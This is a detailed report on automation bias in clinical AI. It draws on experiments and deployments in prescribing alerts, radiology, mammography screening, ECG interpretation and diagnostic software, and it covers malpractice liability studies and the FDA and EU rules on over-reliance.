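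The comparison with no AI is also weaker because Bernstein and colleagues chose the images for the wrong labels from those that the radiologists had read well on their own. The four cancers may have looked easier in that first reading than they really were. If so, some later misses would have happened without the wrong label. This does not affect the comparisons between the three AI systems, which gave the same labels.

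### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Errors of omission | Errors of commission | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson about both errors | No detectable change | Fell by a third, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six | One simulator experiment with students (Skitka) |
| Order to check, or "Verify" on screen | No detectable change | No detectable change | Same experiment, which could have missed small effects |
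| Second person | No change for students; not measured separately in screening | No change for students; not measured separately in screening | Same experiment, and one screening study with no unaided second readings |
| Withholding doubtful outputs | Missed treatments rose by 35%; missed diagnoses rose by 18%, possibly by chance | False diagnoses fell from 43% to 21% | One randomised experiment with 259 clinicians and unusually accurate withholding (Jabbour and colleagues) |
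| Deciding before seeing the AI | Not measured separately; readers with breast screening software still missed unmarked cancers | Less agreement with wrong output in three experiments, no benefit in a fourth | Several experiments, none on human diagnosis with a wrong AI; some good advice also lost |
| Accuracy rating and traffic light | Not measured separately | Not measured separately; overall scores rose 7.6 points | One randomised trial with 72 physicians |
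| Box around the suspicious area | Not tested | Fewer wrong "normal" labels accepted; no clear change for wrong "abnormal" labels | Five radiologists, with the box always last (Bernstein and colleagues) |
| Deleting the AI's result | Not tested | Slightly fewer wrong "abnormal" labels accepted; no clear change for wrong "normal" labels | Same five radiologists |

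## Is accepting a wrong suggestion a bias or reasonable trust?

Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion makes clinicians reject some good advice along with the bad. Whether this safeguard is worthwhile depends partly on whether clinicians who accept a wrong suggestion are doing anything wrong, as the word "bias" implies. A clinician who can't tell which outputs are wrong does best by following an aid that is more accurate than she is, even though she will then repeat its errors.

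Suppose a radiologist judges 80% of mammograms correctly and his AI judges 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 18 of every 100 cases the AI is right and he is wrong, and in 8 he is right and the AI is wrong. If he has no other clue about who is right, he should adopt the AI's answer in all 26 disagreements, which raises his accuracy from 80% to 90%. A researcher who looked only at the cases the AI got wrong would find that the radiologist had given up every correct judgement. The medical students in the prescribing experiment gave up 61% of their correct judgements after false alerts, and the lung pathologists gave up 35% of theirs. The radiologist would look far more biased than either group, although adopting the AI's answer was the best use of what he knew.

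Real clinicians usually have some sense of when to follow the AI, because they are surer of some cases than others. A radiologist who followed the AI when he was unsure and kept his own answer when he was sure could do better than 90%. So accepting a wrong suggestion is easiest to defend as reasonable trust where clinicians have little sense of when they, or the AI, are likely to be wrong.

### How often can an aid be wrong and still help?

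Suppose an aid adds g percentage points to clinicians' accuracy when it is right and costs them l points when it is wrong. If it is wrong in a share e of cases, its average effect is:

(1 − e) × g − e × l

The aid improves accuracy overall if its error rate, e, is below g ÷ (g + l), where g is the accuracy gained when the AI is right and l is the accuracy lost when it is wrong. For the radiologist who adopts every answer, g is 20 points (from 80% to 100%) and l is 80 points (from 80% to 0%). His break-even point is an AI error rate of 20%, the same as his own, so copying the AI improves his accuracy if it makes fewer mistakes than he does.

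In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, students' omission rate fell by 40.8 percentage points when the software gave correct alerts and rose by 28.7 when it failed to warn them. The software could therefore miss up to about 59% of the dangerous drugs, or 40.8 ÷ (40.8 + 28.7), before students prescribed more of them than they did without it, provided that they kept responding in the same way. In the experiment, the software missed the danger in half of the aided scenarios, yet students prescribed 43% of the dangerous drugs across all the aided scenarios and 49% without the aid. Correct alerts could help this much because students missed nearly half of the dangers on their own.

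No comparable gain offsets the harm from false alerts. Unaided students left out only 7.4% of the safe drugs, so a correct aid could hardly improve on that, and its 2.1-point gain could be chance. False alerts raised that rate by 56.9 points. For safe drugs alone, the software would have to be wrong less than 4% of the time to help students, and if the small gain was chance, any false alert would leave them worse off. The benefit of catching dangerous drugs therefore has to outweigh the harm of leaving out safe ones. With both kinds of error added together, correct advice gains 42.9 points and wrong advice loses 85.6, so the software helps overall only if it is wrong less than 33% of the time.

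Even 33% may be too high for a clinic, because the experiment tested one safe drug for every dangerous one, while real prescribers write far more safe prescriptions than dangerous ones. Suppose there are 100 dangerous prescriptions and 1,900 safe ones, and the software catches 90 of the dangerous ones. At the students' rates, it would stop about 34 that they would otherwise have prescribed. False alerts on about 60 of the safe prescriptions, or only 3%, would cancel that gain by making the students drop 34 safe drugs.

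That sum treats the two mistakes as equally harmful, but a dangerous drug can kill. If giving a dangerous drug does ten times as much harm as withholding a safe one, the software could raise about 600 false alerts before it did net harm. Prescribers who saw that many would probably start ignoring alerts, including correct ones, so the students' rates would no longer apply.

The same formula gives very different answers for other aids:

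| Aid | Gain when sound | Loss when faulty | Break-even point | Faulty share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing alerts, dangerous drugs only | 40.8 points | 28.7 points | 59% | 50% |
| Prescribing alerts, both errors | 42.9 points | 85.6 points | 33% | 50% |
| Ratings for respiratory failure (2023) | 2.9 points | 11.3 points | 20% | 50% |
| Diagnosis of knee scans | About 11 points | About 10 points | About 50% | About 9% |

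Only the knee experiment used the mistakes of a working AI, whose error rate was far below the break-even point. In the other rows, the researchers chose how often the aid would fail.

### Errors that researchers plant

Critics of this research object that researchers plant far too many errors. Dratsch's staged labels were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. By contrast, IBTimes Australia's *AI Analyzes Cardiac MRI Scans in 3 Seconds, Slightly Outperforming Doctors* describes software that measures how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Researchers ran it on scans from 27,382 patients and found errors in about 1% of them.

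Researchers plant errors because they need enough of them to study. The prescribing experiment gave 120 students three faulty scenarios each. If the software had failed 1% of the time, each student would have had to work through an average of 300 aided scenarios to encounter three failures.

A high rate of planted errors exaggerates how often clinicians go wrong overall, but not necessarily l, the loss each time the aid fails. It may even make l look too small, because people who notice an aid failing become more careful with it. In the Berlin spacecraft simulation, one visible failure affected students' trust much more than one success did. A planted-error experiment can therefore give a rough estimate of l, but the error rate has to come from the software a hospital uses.

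The deception in the prescribing study is harder to excuse, because the researchers told students that testing had shown the alerts to be highly accurate, then made them wrong in half of the aided scenarios. A student who followed a false alert may have been trusting the researchers as much as the software. The situation is not wholly artificial, since hospital staff also hear from managers and manufacturers that a product is accurate. But a claim of high accuracy is a good reason to follow an aid, and if the claim is false, the person who made it bears some of the blame for the error.

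*Augmentation or erosion?* counts the benefit of AI in breast screening and colonoscopy as demonstrated, since randomised trials support it. It counts the harm from relying on AI only as a "signal", its term for findings that rest on a single study or on a design such as a simulated reading experiment. That label seems fair for the size of the harm, but it is a little harsh on the evidence that reliance causes harm, since working AI systems also led some clinicians to give up correct answers in the knee and lung experiments.

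### Radiologists who gave good advice too little weight

Clinicians also ignore good advice, and by some measures this is the larger problem, as Goh's trial and the larynx study suggested.

The most detailed evidence comes from economists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 real patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions or both. The AI was a real system, with no planted errors, that gave the probability of each abnormality. Beforehand, the radiologists learned how it had performed in earlier tests and saw its output for 50 example patients. The researchers measured accuracy by how closely each answer matched the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists,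 because most of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when it was unsure. Distrust is an unlikely explanation, since only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

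Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI and to their own reading. Their model works with odds, the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

final odds = (factor from the AI)^b × (own odds)^d

The AI's prediction should multiply the odds by some factor. The weight a radiologist gives that factor is b, and the weight they give their own reading is d. Both would equal 1 for someone who weighed the evidence perfectly. The researchers define automation bias as b greater than d, and "automation neglect" as b less than d. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own reading.

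Giving the AI's predictions too little weight can't alone explain why the AI sometimes made the radiologists' decisions worse. Someone who adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough, will change a decision only when the evidence justifies it. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 20%. The AI puts it at 40%, partly because of the same shadow. Treated as independent evidence, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds of the condition by six, because 40% is well above the usual 10%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist raises his estimate to about 32%. But he had already counted the shadow, so the AI's prediction might justify a much smaller rise, or even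 a fall if a real case would usually have received a higher prediction. In the data, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while someone combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

A radiologist can make an error by following an AI's advice while giving that advice too little weight overall. Whether this counts as automation bias depends on how researchers infer it. Those who follow Skitka infer it from errors of omission and commission, while Agarwal and colleagues infer it from the weight people give the aid. As a group, the radiologists in their experiment showed the opposite of automation bias, but still did worse on some patients because of the AI. Individuals varied a great deal, and 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it.

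The estimates depend on the specialists' opinions being close to the truth, though the main results held when the researchers defined the correct answer in several other ways. They also depend on probabilities that radiologists reported on a slider from 0 to 100. A radiologist writing an ordinary report doesn't give such a number, and may treat a prediction of 40% differently when the only choice is whether to order another scan.

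### When is following the aid a mistake?

The case for reasonable trust depends on the clinician being unable to tell when the aid is wrong. But an error of commission, by definition, means following wrong advice that she could have checked or already had evidence against. The students in the prescribing experiment had a reliable drug reference one click away and still left out most of the safe drugs that the software wrongly flagged. The claim that the software was highly accurate explains why they trusted the alerts, but not why so many skipped or ignored the reference.

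Checking takes time, and a sensible person doesn't check everything. If an aid is wrong once in 100 cases and a check takes a minute, finding one error takes 100 minutes on average. That time is worth spending if the error could kill someone, but hard to justify if it would rarely change the treatment. So a clinician who accepts a wrong suggestion may have been right not to check it, even if she could have found the error, unless the stakes were high or something about the case should have made her suspicious.

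The definition is also less useful for images, where the evidence against a wrong label may be very faint. If a lung pathologist accepted the AI's wrong label for a slide that showed little evidence against it, he was trusting a source that was usually better than he was, and calling that a bias seems mistaken.

Another reply is that AI has harmed the performance of a clinician who does worse with it than without it, whatever the reason. The woman with the faint distortion has the same untreated cancer whether her radiologist was careless or sensible. The reply is right about the harm, so hospitals should count these cases. But the harm doesn't settle whether the clinician was at fault, and it may be acceptable if the overall gain is larger, as with the side effects of a useful drug. The drug comparison is limited, though, because the gains and losses can fall on different groups of patients,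 as they would with the ratings that were biased towards pneumonia in the oldest patients.

Agarwal and colleagues' reasoning suggests a way to separate misuse of AI from bad luck. Extra information can't lower the average accuracy of someone who uses it correctly, because she could always ignore it. This holds for any group of cases that she can recognise in advance. She can't recognise in advance the cases where the AI is wrong, so losing accuracy on those alone doesn't prove misuse. But she can easily recognise the cases where the AI is unsure, and the radiologists lost accuracy on those, as did the clinicians who read the knee scans. Both groups would have done better to ignore the AI on those cases, so they used it incorrectly.

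Even then, "bias" may be the wrong word, because Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI worked. If the radiologists didn't realise how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own, better training might help. For the AI and radiologists as they were, the researchers calculated that it would be best to give most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI.

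### When errors become rarer and harder to spot

Trusting an AI becomes more reasonable as its accuracy increases relative to that of its users, and recent studies have found AI more accurate than physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, found a much larger gap.

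MAI-DxO starts with a patient's complaint and works towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Lapid, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, it does this with a simulated panel of clinical experts. General physicians worked through the same simulated cases with textbooks and the internet. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

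| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The hard cases are a severe test for a general physician working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams would normally handle them, and the comparison included neither. Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt diagnosed 78.9% of the hard cases, and Microsoft's system added about four points while cutting the estimated cost of tests. Even a physician who uses a language model without a specialized product must decide how far to trust an AI that diagnoses these cases better than she does.

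The study can't show how physicians would have responded to MAI-DxO's mistakes, because none of them used it. Based on the emergency results, if physicians' and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, a physician who always adopted the AI's diagnosis would correct about 43 mistakes in every 100 cases and lose about 9 correct diagnoses. Both numbers would be smaller if physicians and the AI tended to misdiagnose the same patients.

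That makes it hard to follow the usual advice about using AI well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes "calibrated reliance" as forming one's own hypotheses first, treating the AI's output as one piece of evidence and checking any disagreement. By the same calculation, the physician and the AI would both be right in only 38 of the 100 cases. She might have to investigate most of the other 62, and when only one of the two was right, it would usually be the AI.

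The harm from deferring to an AI depends on which errors it still makes. Some will come from cases that no physician could have diagnosed, and following the AI on those leaves nobody worse off. Others will come from facts that are obvious at the bedside but missing from the record. Agarwal and colleagues found that clinical history made radiologists more accurate, so information the AI lacks can be valuable. MAI-DxO can ask for the history, but it was questioning a case file. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that when the file held no answer, the software supplying the information could produce one that nobody had observed in the patient. In a real emergency department, the patient's answer might contradict the AI, and a physician who had stopped listening for contradictions would miss it.

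Errors also become harder to identify when the reference diagnosis may be wrong. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If an AI disagrees with an incorrect reference diagnosis, a physician who rightly sides with the AI could appear to have made an error of commission.

The researchers still want clinicians to verify the heart software's results, but repeating the analysis takes a lot of expert time per error when errors are rare. An expert needs about 13 minutes to analyse a scan, according to IBTimes Australia, and the software needs two or three seconds. At an error rate of 1%, repeating the whole analysis would take about 22 hours of expert time for each patient with an error. The experts' measurements also added little to the software's when the researchers used both to predict which patients would die. Looking over the result is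 much quicker and may catch the obvious failures, but people stop doing this kind of check carefully when they almost never find an error.

Suppose clinicians do stop checking as an AI improves. An AI might be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, 80 of which clinicians would have judged correctly on their own. If they give up 35% of those correct judgements to follow the AI, 28 patients are harmed. With a better AI that is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, clinicians might give up all 8 of the correct judgements they would have made, harming 8 patients. Total harm falls even if clinicians always follow the AI, unless the remaining errors are much more serious than the old ones. But those 8 errors would be difficult to find, because a clinician who always agrees with the AI leaves no disagreement for a colleague to look into.

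## Does it happen in ordinary practice, and who answers for it?

In most of the experiments, no patient's care depended on the clinicians' answers, and the clinicians knew researchers were studying them. Software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), however, has been in ordinary use for decades, and its mistakes appear in patients' records. An ECG machine records the heart's electrical activity, and its software names the rhythm, often before a doctor has looked at the tracing.

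### Heart rhythms that the computer misread

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reviewed 2,298 ECGs on which software had diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. They found that the software was wrong on 442 of them, from 382 of the 1,085 patients. Doctors often treat atrial fibrillation with drugs that steady the rhythm and with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

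For 92 of the 382 patients whose ECGs the software misread (24%), the doctor who ordered the ECG did not correct the error. Ninety patients had unnecessary further tests, and 39 received inappropriate treatment, including heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. Forty-three received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the software's error.

*Black Box Warning* cites this study as evidence of automation bias, which is probably right for many of the 92. But nobody recorded how the doctors would have read the tracings without the software. Some may have read the tracing themselves and been misled by the same electrical interference that caused the computer's error. Bogun and colleagues recommended teaching doctors to recognise such interference and the different abnormal rhythms. This would help doctors who misread a tracing but not those who never looked at it.

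The study also covers errors in only one direction. It began with tracings that the software had labeled atrial fibrillation, so it could not find patients whose atrial fibrillation both the software and their doctors missed. Finding them requires rereading tracings regardless of the software's reading. In *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists came closer to this by rereading 10,279 computer-read ECGs.

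### What the Swedish screening trial can and cannot show

A randomised trial avoids the missing baseline by comparing whole groups of patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women were screened for breast cancer either with AI support or with the standard reading by two radiologists.

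The AI scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For images scoring 8 or more, they could also see the AI's marks after first looking at the images without them.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
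| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial does show that AI support didn't make screening worse on balance. It does not show how many errors the AI caused. If the AI led radiologists to find 50 cancers and to clear 10 that they would have recalled, the trial would record a gain of 40. Most women's images in the AI arm also had one reader instead of two, so the AI was not the only difference between the arms.

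Lång, Josefsson and colleagues examined automation bias in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. They concluded that the AI had not introduced a harmful bias, because the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, with 617 healthy women recalled with AI and 614 without.

That argument is weaker than it looks, partly because the researchers had designed the trial "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They hoped that low scores would make radiologists recall fewer healthy women and that high scores would make them miss fewer cancers. The total number of false alarms could therefore stay the same even if there were fewer at low scores and more at high ones. The false-positive rate also doesn't count cancers that radiologists missed because the score was low.

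The same paper contains better evidence that the radiologists did not simply obey the AI. The AI flagged 490 women as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall all of them except obvious false positives. They recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. The paper does not show how many of the other 301 later turned out to have cancer, so some of the decisions not to recall may have been errors of dismissal.

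### The judgement that nobody writes down

A hospital's records contain the doctor's final report and, if the hospital kept it, the AI's output. They don't contain the judgement the doctor would have made alone, because she had no reason to write it down and may not know it herself once she has seen the output. An error of commission therefore looks the same in the records as an ordinary mistake that happened to match the AI's. Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap, because someone first has to notice that the software misled a colleague, and the clinicians in the knee experiment didn't notice when it misled them.

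Hospitals can keep a record of clinicians' own judgement by having them assess each case before they see the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the images to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had been concerned. Both radiologists' readings stayed on file, uninfluenced by the AI.

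The largest deployment to record a first judgement was in the German screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the AI software. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

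When a radiologist using the software judged a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist could then change the judgement or keep it.

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| Radiologist judged the images normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Consensus meeting recalled the woman | 541 |
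| Further tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and the consensus meeting recalled only about half of the women whose alerts they accepted. Of the women recalled after a radiologist had first called their images normal, 337 had no cancer diagnosis. Each is strictly a negative consultation, but calling all 337 errors of commission would be harsh. A recall is a request for more evidence, and recalls after an accepted alert found cancer 38% of the time, compared with about 14% for all recalls in the AI group. Some of the women might also have been recalled without the alert if the other radiologist had been suspicious.

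The 1,156 rejected alerts are harder to judge because some of the women may have had cancers that the radiologist wrongly dismissed. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check this with two to three years of follow-up.

The same software also tagged more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. The tag appeared before radiologists read the image, so they recorded no unaided reading. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged images and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Much of that difference is reasonable, since the tagged images were easier.

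The published counts still allow a rough test of whether the tag led radiologists to miss cancers, because the AI also analysed the comparison group's images. Among women whose images the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 women in the comparison group and 20 in 154,891 in the AI group. At the comparison group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 in the AI group, so the tag may have led them to miss about 16. If it did, these were errors of commission, because the tag was a claim about the patient.

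This estimate is uncertain. A gap of that size is at the edge of what chance could produce, and the study did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose which software to use for each case, sometimes after seeing the tag, so some readers in the comparison group had seen it too. Radiologists using the AI also recalled slightly more of the tagged women (1.2% against 1.1%), which is hard to reconcile with the tag making them less cautious. Even if the loss was real, it was small compared with the 204 cancers found after radiologists accepted alerts. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged images, screening with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it, instead of 17.6%.

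### What mock jurors hold against a doctor

Whether a doctor accepts an AI's output may also depend on what would happen in court if she were wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who also led the study of radiologists whose AI results were kept or deleted. The main experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

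According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing bleeding in a patient's brain and the other for missing an abnormality in a patient's chest. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often such an AI is wrong.

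| Version of the brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants saw its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

Seeing how often the AI's alarms were false made participants less likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed. In the chest case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

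A radiologist who missed the bleed was about 17 percentage points more likely to lose the case if an AI had found it than if no AI had been used. If the AI had missed it too, the radiologist was only about six points less likely to lose than with no AI, though the benefit was larger when jurors learned that AI makes such mistakes. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right. Because every radiologist in the experiment had missed a real abnormality, the results don't show how jurors would treat one who followed a false alarm.

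An older series of experiments does include doctors who followed bad advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020 to read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI advised her physician to give either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the AI's advice was wrong when the physician accepted it and right when the physician rejected it. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was from 1 to 7, with higher ratings meaning less liability.

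In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries choose between experts hired by each side.

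| The physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The table shows that in 2020, physicians were rated 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whether that dose was standard or high. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised the rating by only 0.68 points, so participants cared more about whether the physician had agreed with the AI than about whether the treatment was usual. Legal scholars had predicted the opposite, that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would risk liability because courts favour standard care.

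The AI's backing still helped in 2023, but by 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Tacconelli and colleagues present their study as a successful replication, but it reproduced the pattern and not the size of the effect. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the studies may have kept different kinds of participants, since each excluded many people who failed its checks. Among the Germans, the AI's backing raised every rating, although not every difference was statistically significant.

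In all these experiments, participants read one written case, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate together. Most real claims settle, and Bettelheim reports that there are few precedents on AI and malpractice in fields like radiology. Tobia and colleagues argue that the results still matter for settlements, because lawyers consider what a jury would probably decide when they negotiate.

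### Which errors the law encourages

Liability probably pushes doctors towards some errors of commission more than others. Suppose a radiologist considers a shadow on a mammogram harmless but the AI marks it. If he clears the woman and she has cancer, jurors will see a doctor who overruled a correct warning. If he recalls her and she is healthy, she has an anxious week and an extra scan but is unlikely to sue. Accepting the mark is legally safer for him, even when he is fairly sure it is wrong. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and patients' anxiety.

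If instead the radiologist suspects cancer and the AI's label is "benign", dropping the recall gives him little legal protection, so recalling the woman is again the safer choice. The law therefore gives doctors a reason to accept the AI's false alarms but hardly any reason to accept its false reassurance. This fits Bernstein's experiment with radiologists, where the one clear effect of deleting the AI's results was fewer unnecessary scans, but a study with so few readers is weak support for a theory about lawsuits.

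Treatment is different because either choice can injure the patient. In the chemotherapy case, the physician who gave the wrong dose on the AI's advice fared better than one who gave the wrong dose against it. A doctor concerned about liability therefore has a reason to follow the AI whenever she is unsure, and sometimes even when she disagrees with it. Tobia and colleagues point out that she should still reject the advice if she believes strongly enough that it will harm the patient, since an unharmed patient has no claim.

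A change in workflow may reduce the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein's group gave 282 people a hypothetical malpractice case in which the radiologist had reviewed the scan either once or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single review, compared with 53% after two, although the mistake was the same. A hospital that wanted to protect itself would therefore have its doctors decide before they see the AI's result. This is also one of the safeguards against accepting wrong output. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether the second review would help a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality. Axios raises the question of whether doctors can find the time.

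### Who should pay

Johns Hopkins researchers, whose article Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital that adopted it or the regulator. The researchers think responsibility shifts to the human because the human appears to be in control.

Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, holds that a doctor who rejects good AI advice risks an allegation of negligence, and one who follows bad advice may become the "liability sink" for a system she does not control (as summarised in Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*). Part of the problem is that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A patient therefore can't use that Act to claim against the maker of a standalone AI and must usually prove that someone was negligent.

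On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI or to follow its recommendation. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the policy would also make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable when a defective product harms a patient. Protecting doctors who decline AI advice would remove the penalty that mock jurors impose on them. The rule on defective products leaves open who is liable when an AI that is right 99 times in 100 misleads someone, because the AI may not count as defective.

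Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose hospital has told her to use an AI for chest pain. She believes, correctly, that it is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The AI gives a 76% chance of one condition, which fits the patient's symptoms, and she starts treatment. The patient has a different condition, for which that treatment is very risky. Under ordinary negligence law she may be at fault if a specialist would have decided correctly. Holm and colleagues argue that the hospital created the conditions for her mistake, and that doctors in her position are not negligent in most cases.

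Holm and colleagues propose compensating patients without asking who was at fault, as New Zealand does. Its scheme pays for injuries that are not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment. With AI-induced errors, this would also mean that nobody had to prove what the doctor would have decided without the AI. Holm and colleagues concede that such schemes can cost more, and critics argue that they weaken the deterrent against careless practice. The hospital also would not learn from a payment whether its doctors were deferring too much to the AI.

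### What the FDA asks of software makers

The FDA discusses automation bias most fully in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which decision-support software it regulates as a medical device. The current version was issued on 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Congress exempted some software from regulation in 2016 if it meets four criteria. One is that the software does not analyse medical images or signals, so mammogram and ECG readers are not exempt. The guidance therefore matters most for software that works from records and text, such as prescribing alerts and written advice.

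The FDA considers automation bias under the fourth criterion, which requires that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. CITI Program, a research-training provider, reports that the FDA thinks people are especially likely to over-rely on software when a decision is urgent. Software for urgent decisions therefore generally fails the criterion and remains a regulated device. The National Law Review reports that the FDA also weighs how far the software automates the decision.

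*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by another law firm, Covington, finds little real change. The 2022 version placed urgency under a different criterion, but the outcome for urgent software is the same, and the FDA still has not defined which decisions are urgent. Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

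The FDA's 2022 version named errors of both commission and omission as results of automation bias, but it did not set different tests for them. The remaining test suits errors of commission better, because a clinician who can see why the software recommends a drug has something to check. When prescribing software fails to warn of a dangerous drug, there is no recommendation and so no basis to review. Even people who can check the software do not always do so, as the medical students in the prescribing experiment showed.

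The FDA recommends that makers who want the exemption state in plain language whom the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed and tested it, and its known limitations. It also recommends that the software's output point out missing or unusual patient data. Information on known limitations could help with omissions if it includes how often the software fails to warn. The recommendations place no duty on the clinician.

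### What the EU asks of makers and hospitals

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include most AI that needs outside approval as a medical device. It requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also allow those people to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

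Article 14 does not distinguish omission from commission. It refers to relying on the system's output, which plainly covers a wrong "benign" label. Whether an unmarked mammogram counts as output is less clear, although a radiologist can rely on it just as heavily. A maker could satisfy the wording by warning about wrong labels, without explaining what an unmarked image does and does not mean.

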